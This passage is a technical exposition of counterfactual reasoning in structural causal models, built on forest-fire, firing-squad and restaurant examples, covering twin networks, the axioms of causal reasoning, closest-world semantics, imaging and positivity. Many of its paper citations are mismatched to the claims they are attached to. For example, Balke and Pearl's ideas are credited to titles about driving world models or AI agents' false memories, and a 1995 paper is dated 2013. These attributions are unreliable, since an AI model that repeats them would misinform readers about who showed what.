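Abduction also makes U_L and U_M dependent, although they were independent before the observation. If there was a fire and no match, there must have been lightning. Someone who stored only the two updated probabilities, 0.36 for U_L = 1 and 0.71 for U_M = 1, and still treated the variables as independent would calculate a probability of only 0.82 for the fire already observed. The update therefore has to assign probabilities to whole contexts. *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning* gives this dependence as one reason why the updated distribution is usually more complicated than the original, and describes abduction as the step that takes the most computation. In the forest example, it only requires dividing by 0.28, but in a large model, one has to work backwards from the outputs of many functions to the inputs that could have produced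 them.

### Which equation breaks

The three contexts that remain after abduction lead to these counterfactual assignments:

| U_L, U_M | Probability given the fire | L, MD, FF under do(MD = 0) | L = U_L | MD = U_M | FF = max(L, MD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.286 | 1, 0, 1 | holds | holds | holds |
| 0, 1 | 0.643 | 0, 0, 0 | holds | broken | holds |
| 1, 1 | 0.071 | 1, 0, 1 | holds | broken | holds |

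If U_M = 0, the arsonist dropped no match, so supposing that he dropped none changes nothing. If U_M = 1, he did drop one, so the counterfactual assignment violates the equation MD = U_M. The probability that the assignment violates this equation is 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71. The equations for lightning and fire still hold, and the prediction step relies on both.

So in most of the cases the observer has to consider, the answer depends on an impossible assignment, which has a probability of 0 in the unmodified model. *An Algorithmic Treatment of Causal Unit Selection* defines the model's joint distribution so that an assignment has a positive probability only if the context and the equations imply it.

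Avoiding impossible assignments by discarding the contexts that lead to them would change the question. Only U_L = 1, U_M = 0 would remain, and the forest burns in that context, so the answer would be 1. The question would then be whether there was a fire given that there was a fire and no match. This excludes every fire the arsonist started, and the original question is mostly about those fires.

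### More evidence, and hidden causes

The answer can move in either direction as the observer learns more:

| Evidence | Probability of a fire had there been no match | Probability that MD = U_M breaks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| FF = 1 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| FF = 1, MD = 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| FF = 1, MD = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| FF = 1, L = 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the third row, the observer finds the match. The match is enough to explain the fire, so the fire is no longer evidence of lightning, and the probability of lightning falls back to 0.1. This assumes that the weather and the arsonist are independent. With the earlier probabilities, the arsonist prefers to act during lightning storms, so the match is itself evidence of lightning, and the same calculation gives 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

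When the evidence includes both L and MD, it determines the context completely and the answer needs no probabilities. Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models*, a conference paper from 1995 that later went online, start with a case of this kind. A captain signals to a firing squad whether to shoot a prisoner. Bob, one of the riflemen, fires if and only if the captain gives the signal, and the prisoner dies if Bob fires or the captain gives the signal, since the other riflemen will shoot too:

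B = C
T = B or C

Suppose Bob fires and the prisoner dies, and we want to know whether the prisoner would have lived if Bob hadn't fired. Abduction gives C = 1, since Bob fires only on the signal. The action step replaces B = C with B = 0. T is still 1, so the prisoner would have died anyway.

Balke and Pearl designed the method to block the inference from "Bob did not fire" to "the captain gave no signal". They accept this inference when someone observes the normal system. But they think a counterfactual "invites unexpected eventualities", such as Bob deciding not to fire, which are not evidence about the captain. Replacing B = C removes the only way that supposing something about Bob could change conclusions about the captain. The economist Herbert Simon and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher got the same result in 1966 by allowing only inferences from causes to effects. Balke and Pearl claim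 that one advantage of replacing equations is that it also works in models with feedback loops.

The second version allows for accidents. Bob may fire without a signal, his rifle may jam, the prisoner may die of fright, and all the riflemen may miss. Suppose the captain signals for the prisoner's release, but the prisoner dies. A single accident could explain this, either Bob firing without a signal or the prisoner dying of fright. If Bob had not fired, the prisoner would have lived in the first case and died in the second, so the answer depends on which accident is more likely. Supposing that Bob did not fire breaks an equation only in the first case, because it overrides the mechanism that made him fire. In the second case Bob never fired, so the supposition is already true.

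Balke and Pearl had practical uses in mind, including planning and economic policy. When a plan goes wrong, the planner has to work out from the present situation whether an earlier decision or an outside event was to blame, and then whether a different decision would have helped. Governments set taxes in response to economic conditions, much as the arsonist who prefers storms responds to the weather, so records of past tax changes can be misleading about the effects of a new one.

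### Two worlds with one context

The three steps change the model halfway through the calculation, after the observer has used the original equations for abduction. *Counterfactual Probabilities*, an earlier conference paper by the same two researchers, keeps both versions of the model in view. Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, mark the variables of the altered world with an asterisk and let both worlds share the exogenous variables. The result is a *twin network*. For the forest it has six equations:

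| Actual world | Altered world |
|---|---|
| L = U_L | L* = U_L |
| MD = U_M | MD* = 0 |
| FF = max(L, MD) | FF* = max(L*, MD*) |

The question is now an ordinary conditional probability, P(FF* = 1 | FF = 1). It equals the total probability of the contexts in which the forest burns in both worlds, 0.1, divided by the probability of a fire in the actual world, 0.28. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (2025) proves that the twin network and the three steps give the same distribution if every subset of the endogenous variables has a unique solution. This condition holds for all acyclic models and some with feedback loops.

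The observer saw FF = 1, which is a fact about the actual world. *Causal Structure Learning Assumptions Shape Counterfactual Safety* calls the two halves the "evidence world" and the "intervention world", and enters the observation only in the evidence world. Entering FF* = 1 as well would assume the answer. A subtler version of this mistake is to replace the equation before updating on the fire. In the submodel only lightning can start a fire, so the update would leave only contexts with lightning and the answer would be 1. That calculation fits a different case, in which someone prevents the match from falling and the forest still burns.

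Some facts about the actual world remain true in the altered one. If the observer saw lightning, then L* = 1 as well, because U_L and the equation for lightning are unchanged. In general, an intervention can change the effects of the altered variable but not its causes. *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition* derives this from all the other equations staying intact. So one doesn't need a separate rule about which observations to keep, because one can carry over the context and recalculate everything else.

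*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* describes its target as the outcome of a different action in the same world, with the other road users moving as they did. This is correct only for road users who would not have reacted to the different action. If the car had braked, the driver behind might have braked too, so the calculation should keep her alertness and reaction time but recompute her movements.

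Since L* always equals L, the twin network needs only one of them. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), a study of false memories in autonomous AI agents, uses the general rule of merging a variable with its counterpart if the two have identical parents. The forest's twin network then has the graph U_L → L → FF ← MD ← U_M, with L → FF* ← MD* attached. The action step has removed the arrow from U_M to MD*.

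The graph also shows why finding the match changed the answer. The only path between MD and FF* is MD → FF ← L → FF*. Until an observer knows whether there was a fire, this path transmits no information, because the match and the lightning are independent causes of FF. Once the observer knows that FF = 1, learning about one cause changes the probability of the other. Finding a match therefore lowers the probability of FF* = 1 from 0.36 to 0.1, and learning that there was none raises it to 1. Standard algorithms for probabilistic networks can do these updates automatically, which Balke and Pearl claim as another advantage of their method.

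In the twin network, U_M = 1 and MD* = 0 violate no equation, because MD* is a separate variable with its own equation, MD* = 0, and MD = U_M still holds in the actual world. The combination is impossible only if MD* stands for the same match as MD, with the same normal mechanism. But the original question was about that match, so the modeller has to treat MD* and MD as the same match when turning the answer back into a statement about the forest.

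### Three axioms

Effectiveness, composition and reversibility, the requirements that link potential outcomes to SCMs, are rules for reasoning about Y_x(u). In the symbols of *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, x is an intervention on any set of variables, possibly empty, and Y_xw(u) is the value of Y when one also sets W to w. The examples in this table all use the context U_L = 0, U_M = 1, in which the arsonist alone starts the fire:

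| Axiom | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | X_xw(u) = x | Under do(MD = 0), MD = 0. |
| Composition | If W_x(u) = w and Y_x(u) = y, then Y_xw(u) = y | Without intervention, MD = 1 and FF = 1. So FF = 1 under do(MD = 1). |
| Reversibility | If Y_xw(u) = y and W_xy(u) = w, then Y_x(u) = y | FF = 1 under do(MD = 1), and MD = 1 under do(FF = 1). So FF = 1 without intervention. |

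The impossible assignments come from effectiveness. Here U_M = 1, and the intervention do(MD = 0) does not change the context, so effectiveness requires MD = 0 while U_M = 1. Avoiding this combination would require changing the context, as backtracking counterfactuals do.

Composition explains why the context U_L = 1, U_M = 0 caused no problem in the worked example. No match was dropped in that context, so do(MD = 0) set MD to the value it already had, and the counterfactual state was the same as the actual state.

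Reversibility is less obvious, and both of its conditions matter. When U_L = 0 and U_M = 0, forcing a match to fall would start a fire, but forcing a fire to start would not make the arsonist drop a match. So the axiom doesn't apply, and there is no fire in this context.

In an acyclic model, reversibility follows from composition because W and Y can't both affect each other. If W does not affect Y, then Y has the value y even if we don't set W. If Y does not affect W, then W has the value w even if we don't set Y. By composition, setting W to w then changes nothing, so Y must already be y. *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* therefore omits reversibility from its axioms for acyclic models. Effectiveness, composition, the requirement that every variable has exactly one value, and a ban on causal cycles are enough, together with ordinary logic, to derive every statement in the paper's language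 that holds in all acyclic models.

The ban has to cover cycles of every length. Halpern gives an example with three variables arranged in a ring, each with the range 0, 1, 2. Each variable is 2 if the next one is 1, and 0 otherwise. No two of them affect each other, but all three together form a loop. The equations still have exactly one solution under every intervention, and without intervention all three variables are 0. Reversibility also holds in this model. For models that may have loops but always have unique solutions, Halpern replaces the ban on cycles with reversibility as an axiom.

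Reversibility can fail when solutions are not unique. If two beacon keepers watch only each other, so that X = Y and Y = X, lighting either beacon lights the other, but without intervention both may be burning or both may be dark. Halpern's axioms for such models therefore use a weaker version, which guarantees only that some solution has both beacons burning. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) studies laws that allow several outcomes for the same inputs, and shows that even a weak form of reversibility can fail when the model leaves more than one state of affairs open.

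## Impossible assignments as possible worlds

The 28 impossible assignments of the forest model look less strange in an older theory of counterfactuals, which the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis published in 1968 and 1973. In their theory, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true if B holds in the closest worlds where A holds, meaning those most similar to the actual world. A world where the arsonist has his motive and opportunity but drops no match is then another possible world, not far from the actual one.

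### Closest worlds

A *counterfactual structure* has a set of worlds and, for each world w, an ordering of worlds by their closeness to w. In Halpern's version, the ordering must be transitive, and w must be closer to itself than any other world is, a requirement philosophers call *centering*. Centering ensures that if A is true at w, the closest world where A is true is w itself, so "if A, then B" is true at w exactly when B is.

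Each world also has a set of *accessible* worlds, and only these can be closest. If A holds at none of them, every counterfactual that begins with "if A" is *vacuously* true, because there is no accessible A-world that could be a counterexample. Stalnaker assumed that there is always a single closest A-world, while Lewis allowed ties.

The theory doesn't specify which worlds are close. Two people can accept all of it and still disagree about whether the forest would have burned without the match, because they judge similarity differently.

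### Building the worlds from a causal model

Halpern uses a causal model to supply the ordering:

1. The worlds are all the assignments to the exogenous and endogenous variables, 32 in the forest.
2. The worlds accessible from a given world are those with the same context. There are 8 of them, counting the world itself.
3. For each context, start from the solution of the original model. For each intervention do(X = x), find the solution of the submodel in the same context, and make it the closest world to the starting point at which X = x.

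The third step makes many demands on one ordering, but in an acyclic model they are compatible. One suitable ordering compares two worlds by the equations they break. Take the equations in causal order (L, then MD, then FF) and find the first one that only one of the two worlds breaks. The world that keeps this equation is closer. In the context U_L = 1, U_M = 1, this gives:

| Rank | L, MD, FF | Broken equations |
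|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | none |
| 1 | 1, 1, 0 | FF |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1 | MD |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0 | MD, FF |
| 4 | 0, 1, 1 | L |
| 5 | 0, 1, 0 | L, FF |
| 6 | 0, 0, 0 | L, MD |
| 7 | 0, 0, 1 | L, MD, FF |

A counterfactual is evaluated at the first row of the table where its antecedent holds. For MD = 0 that is rank 2, where the forest burns. For L = 0 and MD = 0 together it is rank 6, where the forest doesn't burn. These results match those of the corresponding interventions, and the method works for all 27 interventions. It works because the submodel's solution comes before every other world where X = x. At the first variable on which the two worlds differ, all earlier variables have the same values in both, so the submodel's solution satisfies that variable's equation and the other world violates it.

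The ordering has to treat a break upstream as a larger departure than a break downstream, because the simpler method of counting broken equations can leave ties. For example, when the wood is wet and FF = min(L, MD), three of the worlds without a fire, (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), break one equation each, but do(FF = 0) leads only to the first.

Halpern proves that a statement about interventions is true in an acyclic causal model, in a given context, exactly when it is true at the corresponding solution in the structure built this way. Impossible assignments can therefore serve as ordinary possible worlds. The theorem doesn't independently support the model's answers, though, because the construction takes its ordering from the equations. A modeller with the wrong equation for the fire will also get the wrong closest worlds.

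### What happens when worlds are missing

Halpern calls a structure *full* if every combination of endogenous values occurs at some world accessible from each world. In a full structure, a closest world with X = x always exists, so no intervention leads to a contradiction.

If a modeller deletes every impossible assignment, the only accessible world left in the context U_L = 1, U_M = 1 is the actual one, where a match falls. "If no match had fallen, the forest would have burned" and "if no match had fallen, the forest would not have burned" are then both vacuously true, as is every other counterfactual with a false antecedent. Making the solutions for other contexts accessible would avoid this, but only by changing the context, since U_M is 0 in every solution without a match.

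Deleting a single world can be worse than deleting them all, because the error is harder to notice. Without the world at rank 2, the first row with MD = 0 is rank 3, where lightning strikes and nothing burns. The structure then gives the definite but wrong answer that the forest would not have burned without the match. Deleting the world at rank 7 does the least damage, because only the intervention that sets all three variables leads there, and so only counterfactuals with that antecedent become vacuous.

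### One closest world or several

The ranking above has no ties, so every intervention leads to exactly one world. Under a given intervention, any outcome therefore either would have occurred or would not have. This principle, *conditional excluded middle*, is the main reason Lewis objected to unique closest worlds.

Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, addresses the objection with the case of a patient who dies after receiving no treatment for a condition that is fatal without it. Treatment works for some people, but an SCM must put her in a context where it would certainly have saved her or one where it certainly would not have. Beckers wants to say both that she might have recovered with treatment and that she might not have. In his models, a structural function can return a set of values, here {0, 1} for a treated patient, so supposing that she was treated leads to two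 worlds. For the inputs that actually occurred, the function keeps the value it actually produced, so if the patient was treated and recovered, it remains true that she would recover if treated.

A defender of standard SCMs can express the same uncertainty as a probability distribution over contexts. The two sides would still disagree about whether there is a fact about this patient to be uncertain of. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn, whom Beckers quotes, think that believing in such facts makes sense only if the present state of the universe determines its whole future.

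### The dispute with Galles and Pearl

In 1998, David Galles and Judea Pearl compared SCMs with Lewis's theory of counterfactuals and concluded that, for acyclic models, SCMs add no restrictions to counterfactuals beyond Lewis's. The conclusion spread, and by 2009 Wikipedia described the two theories as compatible. Halpern objects that Galles and Pearl's results contradict the claim as worded, because they had shown that reversibility holds in acyclic SCMs but can fail in Lewis's structures.

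Halpern's example of such a failure has three variables with values 0 and 1 and a world for each of the eight assignments. The actual world is (0, 0, 0), the next closest is (1, 0, 0), then comes (1, 1, 1), and the other five are further away. This ordering makes three counterfactuals true:

- If X₁ and X₂ were 1, X₃ would be 1.
- If X₁ and X₃ were 1, X₂ would be 1.
- If X₁ were 1, X₂ would be 0.

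By reversibility, the first two imply that X₂ would be 1 if X₁ were 1, which contradicts the third. An SCM with unique solutions therefore can't reproduce this pattern, but a closeness ordering can rank (1, 0, 0) ahead of (1, 1, 1).

Pearl told Halpern in 2010 that he had meant the restriction to acyclic models to apply to both theories. Nobody had defined acyclicity for counterfactual structures, so Halpern did. He calls a full structure without ties *recursive* if its variables have an order in which setting a later variable never changes an earlier one, regardless of what else has been set. In the example, setting either X₂ or X₃ changes the other, so no such order exists. Halpern also shows how to turn any recursive structure, viewed from one of its worlds, into an acyclic SCM that makes the same statements true. Galles and Pearl's claim is correct when both theories are restricted in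 this way.

Their argument for it still fails. They had checked Lewis's axioms against SCMs one at a time, and had set one aside as irrelevant because it concerned suppositions of the form "if A or B", which interventions can't express. Halpern found a model in which this omission matters. Its equations fit three beacon keepers in a ring, each of whom lights his beacon if and only if the previous beacon is burning and the next one is dark:

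X₁ = 1 if X₃ = 1 and X₂ = 0, and otherwise 0
X₂ = 1 if X₁ = 1 and X₃ = 0, and otherwise 0
X₃ = 1 if X₂ = 1 and X₁ = 0, and otherwise 0

Despite the feedback, there is exactly one solution under every intervention. Without intervention all three beacons are dark. Lighting one of them gives:

| Intervention | X₁, X₂, X₃ |
|---|---|
| do(X₁ = 1) | 1, 1, 0 |
| do(X₂ = 1) | 0, 1, 1 |
| do(X₃ = 1) | 1, 0, 1 |

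No ordering by closeness can produce these results. The first beacon burns in both (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), so the first row requires (1, 1, 0) to be closer than (1, 0, 1). Similarly, the second row requires (0, 1, 1) to be closer than (1, 1, 0), and the third requires (1, 0, 1) to be closer than (0, 1, 1). These requirements form a cycle, which is impossible in a transitive ordering.

None of these counterfactuals contains an "or", but Halpern's proof that they conflict with Lewis's theory uses the closest world in which at least one beacon burns. The proof relies on the axiom that if C would hold if A held, and would also hold if B held, then C would hold if A or B held. Halpern also shows that the conflict can't be derived without this axiom. Galles and Pearl's argument applies equally to the ring and to acyclic models, but its conclusion is false for the ring.

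In a model with feedback, an intervention can have a definite result that is not the closest world under any ordering. Halpern suspects that the problem is with models like the ring, since he knows of no interesting real situation that any of them captures. Physics equations that relate pressure and volume do contain circular dependencies, and an intervention in such a system may have several solutions, which Halpern compares to Lewis's ties. He conjectures that the feedback models people need in practice will fit Lewis's theory.

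### Moving probability between worlds

Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, extends the comparison to probabilities. Updating on an observation divides the probability of the excluded worlds among all the remaining ones, in proportion to what those already have. *Imaging*, an operation that Lewis defined, moves the probability of each excluded world only to the worlds closest to *it*. If S_A(w′) is the set of A-worlds closest to w′, the probability of w after imaging on A is

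P(w \ A) = Σ_w′ P(w′) · P(w | S_A(w′))

The last factor is the share of w′'s probability that w receives. A world where A already holds is closest to itself, so it keeps its own probability.

Pearl shows that imaging on X = x gives the same result as do(X = x) under two conditions. Worlds that share the whole history up to the action must count as equally close, and equally close worlds must receive probability in proportion to what they had before. Take the arsonist who prefers thunderstorms, and leave the exogenous variables out of the worlds:

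| L, MD, FF | Original probability | After observing MD = 0 | After imaging on MD = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.6 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.4 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Imaging moves the stormy world's probability of 0.3 with a match to the stormy world without one, and the clear world's probability of 0.1 with a match to the clear world without one. The probability of a fire is then 0.4, the same as under do(MD = 0).

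Pearl derives the first condition from counting the mechanisms one has to alter (Lewis's "miracles"). In the wet wood example, the count alone isn't enough, because it allows ties with worlds that have a different history. The second condition causes trouble if the worlds include U_L and U_M, because the closest world may then combine U_M = 1 with MD = 0. That combination has an original probability of 0, and a share in proportion to 0 is undefined. Halpern's construction avoids the problem because each solution has only one closest world for a given intervention, so that world receives all the probability.

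### Suppositions with "or"

Imaging works for any proposition A, including suppositions such as "if there had been no lightning or no match". An intervention can't represent this one, because it replaces an equation with a specific constant, and the supposition doesn't determine which equation to replace.

In the ranking for the forest, the first row with L = 0 or MD = 0 is rank 2, where lightning strikes and no match falls. That row comes first only because L's equation is placed before MD's, an order the equations don't require. L and MD don't affect each other, so the order MD, L, FF would work equally well, and the closest such world would then have a match and no lightning. Both rankings give the same results for all 27 interventions.

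In both of these worlds the forest burns, so the closest-world theory does determine that much. Other rules give different answers even here. The philosopher R. A. Briggs, in *Interventionist counterfactuals* (2012), accepts "if A or B, then C" only if C would hold under A, under B, and under both together. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, criticise this rule as unjustified. Their own rule makes the counterfactual true if at least one setting of the variables in the antecedent satisfies it and leads to C. In the context U_L = 1, U_M = 1, the results for "if there had been no lightning or no match" are:

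| Rule | The forest would have burned | The forest would not have burned |
|---|---|---|
| Closest worlds | true | false |
| Briggs | false | false |
| Halpern and Pass | true | true |

The disagreement is about the case with neither lightning nor a match, in which nothing burns. The closest-world theory excludes that case because it is further away than the others. Briggs's rule requires a fire there too, while Halpern and Pass's rule lets that one case make the second statement true. Halpern and Pass admit that their rule looks ad hoc, but adopt it because it makes their general definition of a cause agree with the earlier one for causal models. *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents* (Rosella and Sprenger, 2023) instead gives such a counterfactual a probability, which is a weighted average over the submodels that make its antecedent true.

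Pearl thinks the missing information is about how someone would choose. In his example, a visitor to a town with three restaurants has just eaten badly at the first and says they should have asked the taxi driver for either of the other two. Drivers take 80% of their customers to the first restaurant and 10% to each of the others. If the second and third keep their ratio once the first is excluded, the driver would have chosen each with probability 0.5.

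Now suppose there are two types of driver. One driver in ten always goes to the third restaurant. The others go to the first restaurant eight times out of nine and to the second the rest of the time. The overall percentages are the same as before. But if the first restaurant is excluded and each type keeps its own ratio, the 90% who never use the third restaurant all go to the second, so the probabilities are now 0.9 for the second and 0.1 for the third. The probability of good food at the second restaurant, given that the driver is told to go there, doesn't depend on how drivers choose between restaurants.

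In general, imaging on "x₂ or x₃" amounts to a policy of looking at the circumstances z and then choosing between x₂ and x₃ in the ratio P(x₂ | z) : P(x₃ | z). Pearl has a defender of imaging reply that someone who believes the story about the two types should also believe the 0.9, and that without such a story 0.5 is the best guess. Pearl himself thinks that preserving ratios across the whole population is arbitrary, and that the equations alone support only an interval from P(y | do(x₂)) to P(y | do(x₃)).

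Even the interval relies on the assumption that the quality of the food doesn't depend on the driver. Suppose that half of the visitors like only fish and half like only steak, that the second restaurant serves fish and the third steak, and that the driver knows what each visitor likes. Sending everyone to the second restaurant satisfies half of them, as does sending everyone to the third, so both ends of the interval are 0.5. But a driver who chooses a restaurant for each visitor based on what they like satisfies them all.

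Antecedents without "or" can have the same problem. Lassiter argues in *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals* that antecedents frequently contain too little information to determine an intervention. Negation alone causes this when a variable has many values. In an example from Halpern and Pass, Bob is in a room with a bomb that he could defuse by entering a secret 100-digit combination. He runs away and the bomb explodes. If he had not run away, the result would have depended on which digits he entered, which the supposition doesn't specify.

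### Counterfactuals inside counterfactuals

Halpern's construction fixes the closest worlds only around solutions, leaving the ordering around impossible worlds unconstrained. This doesn't affect simple counterfactuals, since they start from the actual world, which is a solution, but it matters for nested ones, such as "if there had been no match, then if there had been no lightning either, the forest would have burned".

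In the context U_L = 1, U_M = 1, the first supposition leads to the state (1, 0, 1), which violates the arsonist's equation, MD = U_M. The second leads from there to the closest world without lightning. If the match is still not dropped, that world is (0, 0, 0) and the forest does not burn. If the arsonist's equation applies again, it is (0, 1, 1) and the forest burns. Both closeness orderings are consistent with Halpern's theorem.

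The original equations can't determine every answer around an impossible world, because of centering. At (1, 0, 1), lightning strikes and no match falls, so "if lightning struck, no match would fall" must be true there. But in the original model, do(L = 1) in the same context leaves the match falling. Halpern and Pass's definition runs into this conflict because it requires every assignment to occur as a state, every state to be the unique closest one to itself, and the closest states to every state to obey the structural equations. If a state breaks the equation for Y, and we suppose that all the other variables have the values they already have, the closest such state is the state itself, where Y has the wrong value. So no structure can meet all three requirements. Applying the third only to solutions removes the conflict, but again leaves the ordering around impossible states undetermined.

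One could fill the gap by treating each equation that a world breaks as if an intervention had replaced it. At (1, 0, 1), MD then stays at 0, and removing the lightning leads to (0, 0, 0), the same result as do(MD = 0) followed by do(L = 0). This seems to be what the nested sentence means, since it contains the word "either".

The method fails when the first intervention sets a variable to the value it already had. In the firing squad, where B = C and the prisoner dies if B or C is 1, suppose that the captain signals, Bob fires and the prisoner dies. Intervening twice makes the sentence "if Bob fired, then if the captain had given no signal, the prisoner would have died" true, because do(B = 1) fixes Bob's shot and do(C = 0) then has no effect on it. Since Bob did fire, *modus ponens* (inferring Q from P and "if P, then Q") implies that the prisoner would have died without the signal. But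 without the signal Bob would not have fired, and the prisoner would have lived.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* presents a similar case from Briggs, about a captain deciding whether to order an execution. Modus ponens can't fail in Lewis's theory, because it follows from even a weak form of centering, in which no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself. *Interventionist counterfactuals and the nearness of worlds* therefore explores whether to stop interpreting interventionist counterfactuals in terms of closeness.

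An assignment shows that an equation has been replaced only if its values violate that equation. In the firing squad example, every variable has its actual value after do(B = 1), so the resulting assignment is the actual world, but the submodel no longer contains the equation B = C. To get the results of repeated interventions right, a world would have to include a list of the replaced equations as well as the values of the variables.

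## Probability zero and the limits of data

Every impossible assignment has probability zero in the unmodified model, and ordinary conditional probability doesn't cover events of that kind. The probability of y given x is a ratio:

P(y | x) = P(x, y) / P(x)

The conditional probability P(y | x) is P(x, y) / P(x), so it is undefined when P(x) = 0. P(y | do(x)) does not require this division. It is the total probability of the contexts in which the submodel with X set to x gives Y = y, so it is defined even if X = x never happens without intervention.

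### A match that never falls

Suppose the arsonist has moved abroad, so that P(U_M = 1) = 0, and lightning strikes with probability 0.1. Only two contexts have a positive probability:

| U_L | U_M | P(u) | MD | FF | FF under do(MD = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

P(FF = 1 | MD = 1) is undefined because P(MD = 1) = 0, which makes the ratio 0/0. But P(FF = 1 | do(MD = 1)) is defined and equals 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. The values in the last column come from max(0, 1) and max(1, 1), which apply the structural function to inputs that never occur in this forest.

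For the same reason, records of the forest can't confirm those values. They show only that nothing burns without lightning or a match, and that lightning alone starts a fire. Four functions of L and MD fit these records:

| Rule for FF | Match only | Lightning and match | P(FF = 1 \| do(MD = 1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(L, MD) | fire | fire | 1 |
| fire if exactly one cause is present | fire | no fire | 0.9 |
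| L | no fire | fire | 0.1 |
| fire if there is lightning and no match | no fire | no fire | 0 |

Giving the match a tiny probability ε and letting ε shrink to zero makes the conditional probability defined, but the limit is guaranteed to equal the effect of the intervention only if the rare match already behaves like an intervention. With FF = max(L, MD), the limit is 1, which is correct. With wet wood and FF = min(L, MD), the intervention gives 0.1, but the limit depends on when the rare match falls. It is 1 if the match falls only in storms, 0 if it falls only under a clear sky, and 0.1 if it falls independently of the weather.

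The difficulty also arises when the arsonist is active. If P(U_M = 1) = 0.2, there are many days without a match, but none of them has U_M = 1. P(FF = 1 | U_M = 1, MD = 0) is therefore undefined, while P(FF = 1 | U_M = 1, do(MD = 0)) is the probability of lightning. Any intervention that changes a variable's value in some context produces a combination like U_M = 1 and MD = 0, which has probability zero without the intervention.

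### Interventional distributions as primitives

In an SCM, the same equations generate the observational and the interventional distributions. *A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality* (Park, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2023) removes this link. Its *causal spaces* combine a probability distribution over a product of ranges with causal kernels, which *Counterfactual spaces* later also used to specify the results of interventions. For the forest without an arsonist, the modeller can give a dropped match probability zero and separately set the probability of a fire if someone drops one to any number from 0 to 1.

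In one example, the coordinates are the altitude and temperature of a random place. The average temperature at an altitude of a metres is (1200 − a)/20 degrees, so places at 1,000 metres average 10 degrees. If someone fixes the altitude, the kernel for temperature is the conditional distribution of temperature given that altitude. If someone heats the place, the kernel for altitude is still the original distribution of altitude, because heating a place doesn't change its altitude. The observational distribution doesn't determine this difference, so the modeller has to specify it.

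Both variables are continuous, so every exact altitude has probability zero. Statisticians can still use probability densities to condition on an altitude if nearby altitudes occur. Intervening still differs from conditioning in such cases. Park and colleagues consider a particle moving at random along a line. Setting its position to 0 at time 1 makes it jump there and continue from 0, with its past unchanged. Observing it at 0 at time 1, by contrast, changes what one should believe about its earlier positions.

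A causal space can represent ice cream sales and shark attacks, which are correlated without either affecting the other, using only those two variables. Park and colleagues count this as an advantage over SCMs with independent exogenous variables, which would also have to include temperature and any other common causes. The advantage is smaller compared with SCMs that allow dependent exogenous variables, such as the one for the arsonist who prefers thunderstorms.

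Causal spaces also need a product structure. If an intervention makes a die land on 6 with certainty, the other five outcomes must have probability zero whatever the causal assumptions, because probabilities sum to one. Park and colleagues therefore define kernels only for separate coordinates, whose values can vary without this logical constraint.

Because of this freedom, fewer results follow automatically. Effectiveness still holds, but composition and reversibility can fail. Park and colleagues also don't distinguish interventions that people can carry out from those they can't. A kernel can specify how covering the sun would affect the temperature of the moon, although nobody can measure this. They accept that existing frameworks are better at expressing the assumptions needed to learn causal effects from data.

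### Positivity

The direct way to learn what a dropped match would do is to drop one. When researchers can't experiment, they try to calculate the effect of an intervention from records, which requires a condition called *positivity*.

Consider again the arsonist who prefers thunderstorms. The weather connects his match to the fire only through lightning, so one can compare days with the same lightning and average over them:

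P(FF = 1 | do(MD = 0)) = Σ_l P(FF = 1 | MD = 0, L = l) · P(L = l)

With the earlier probabilities, this is 0 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, the same as in the submodel. The formula requires some days without a match both among the days with lightning and among the days without lightning. In general, if Z is the set of variables one adjusts for, positivity requires P(X = x | Z = z) > 0 for every z that occurs.

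Now suppose the arsonist never misses a storm. The contexts (U_L, U_M) = (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Half of all days have no match, but none of those days has lightning, so P(FF = 1 | MD = 0, L = 1) is undefined. The rules FF = max(L, MD) and FF = MD both fit the records perfectly, and more years of the same records wouldn't help to choose between them. But preventing the match leaves a 0.4 probability of fire under the first rule and none under the second. If the arsonist missed one storm in a thousand, positivity would hold, but the choice between the rules would depend on a few days.

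Doctors create the same problem when they give a drug to every severely ill patient, because their records then contain no untreated patients who are severely ill to compare. The missing value has to come from outside the records, for example from an experiment, from forests without arsonists, or from an assumption about the function's shape, such as a straight line extended beyond the data. One can also ask a narrower question, such as what the match does on days without lightning. Positivity is needed to learn a structural function from records, but it isn't part of the definition of an SCM, whose functions have a value for every input.

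### Two models that no experiment can separate

Experiments have limits too. Let X be 1 if a patient takes a drug and Y be 1 if she recovers. An independent fair coin U stands for everything else that affects her recovery. Consider two possible equations for Y:

Y = U
Y = X xor U

"X xor U" is 1 if exactly one of X and U is 1. Writing Y₀ and Y₁ for her outcome without and with the drug, the two models give:

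| U | Probability | Y₀, Y₁ if Y = U | Y₀, Y₁ if Y = X xor U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

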